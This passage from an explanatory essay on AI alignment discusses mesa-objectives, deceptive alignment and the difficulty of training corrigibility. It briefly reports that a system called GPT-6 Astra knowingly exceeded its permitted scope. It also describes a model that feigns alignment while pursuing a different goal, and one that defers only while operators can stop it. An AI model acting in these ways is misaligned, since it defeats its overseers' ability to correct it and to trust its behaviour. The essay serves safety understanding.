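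The reply, probably from Yudkowsky, was that this could be circular. While a system is still learning what a "user" is and what a "user" "wants", its designers can't assume it already knows this when it interprets an example. The next commenter on Arbital agreed, and added that a system could use its easier, earlier conclusions to reach harder ones, but its designers would have to think carefully about how this worked and how far to trust the earliest conclusions.

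Language models have since made Christiano's claim about ability more plausible. But developers still have to use further examples to connect a model's knowledge of people to its behavior, and those examples may again fit more than one goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how the connection could fail. The *base objective* is what training rewards. If training produces a system that itself searches for actions that achieve some goal, that goal is its *mesa-objective*. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. As in CoinRun, the agent could learn the wrong goal, such as reaching anything red. Given a blue door and a red object, it would then go to the red object.

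The goal is ambiguous to the designers because both hypotheses fit everything they have seen, but the agent may not be uncertain about its goal. If it already pursues red objects, it has no competing goals to compare and no reason to ask about a blue door. Its uncertainty about the world, such as where the nearest red object is, would not reveal the problem either.

The agent might also know exactly what its designers meant. A capable system with the wrong goal may learn to behave as if it had the right one, which the paper calls *deceptive alignment*. Such a system could ask good questions, predict the designers' answers and represent their intended goal accurately. Resolving the ambiguity would improve its model of the designers without changing the goal it pursues.

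In 2019, the paper described this mainly as a risk from future systems. The cases described earlier, in which GPT-6 Astra knowingly exceeded its permitted scope, were a milder example of the same gap, though they don't show that it had a fixed goal of its own.

Designers can't simply infer a system's goal from its behaviour, because they face the same difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found with people. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's *behavioural objective* as the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. By this definition even a bottle cap has an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. That explains as little as saying that the person with the umbrella wants to do whatever they do.

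An AI system that is uncertain about what people want can still pursue the wrong goal if its uncertainty concerns the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a joke about a system that is supposed to optimize human preferences. It plans to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and it isn't quite sure what that colour is. The system might sincerely ask people about colours, but their answers would resolve all its uncertainty without changing its plan to make paperclips.

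One defence is that the selected goal doesn't have to be perfect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that strange motivations would be dangerous in a system that pursued long-term goals as hard as possible, but argues that developers don't need to build such systems. It also argues that the danger is less worrying at intermediate levels of ability, where AI systems could still help with safety research. On this view, a system could be somewhat wrong about what people want and still be safe if it reliably stayed within limits and accepted correction.

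This makes *corrigibility*, the disposition to accept correction, the goal that training has to get right. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that corrigibility is especially difficult to train and becomes harder as systems become more capable. Corrigibility is meant to keep working in new situations and at new levels of ability, which the training data don't cover.

Corrigibility can be ambiguous in the same way as other goals. If the operators could stop the system throughout training, then "defer to the operators" and "defer to the operators while they can stop you" fit the data equally well. The rules disagree only when the operators have lost control. The designers know which rule they want, and they can easily describe a situation that would show which one the system learned. But actually creating that situation could be catastrophic, and simulating it would be informative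 only if the system couldn't tell it was in a simulation.
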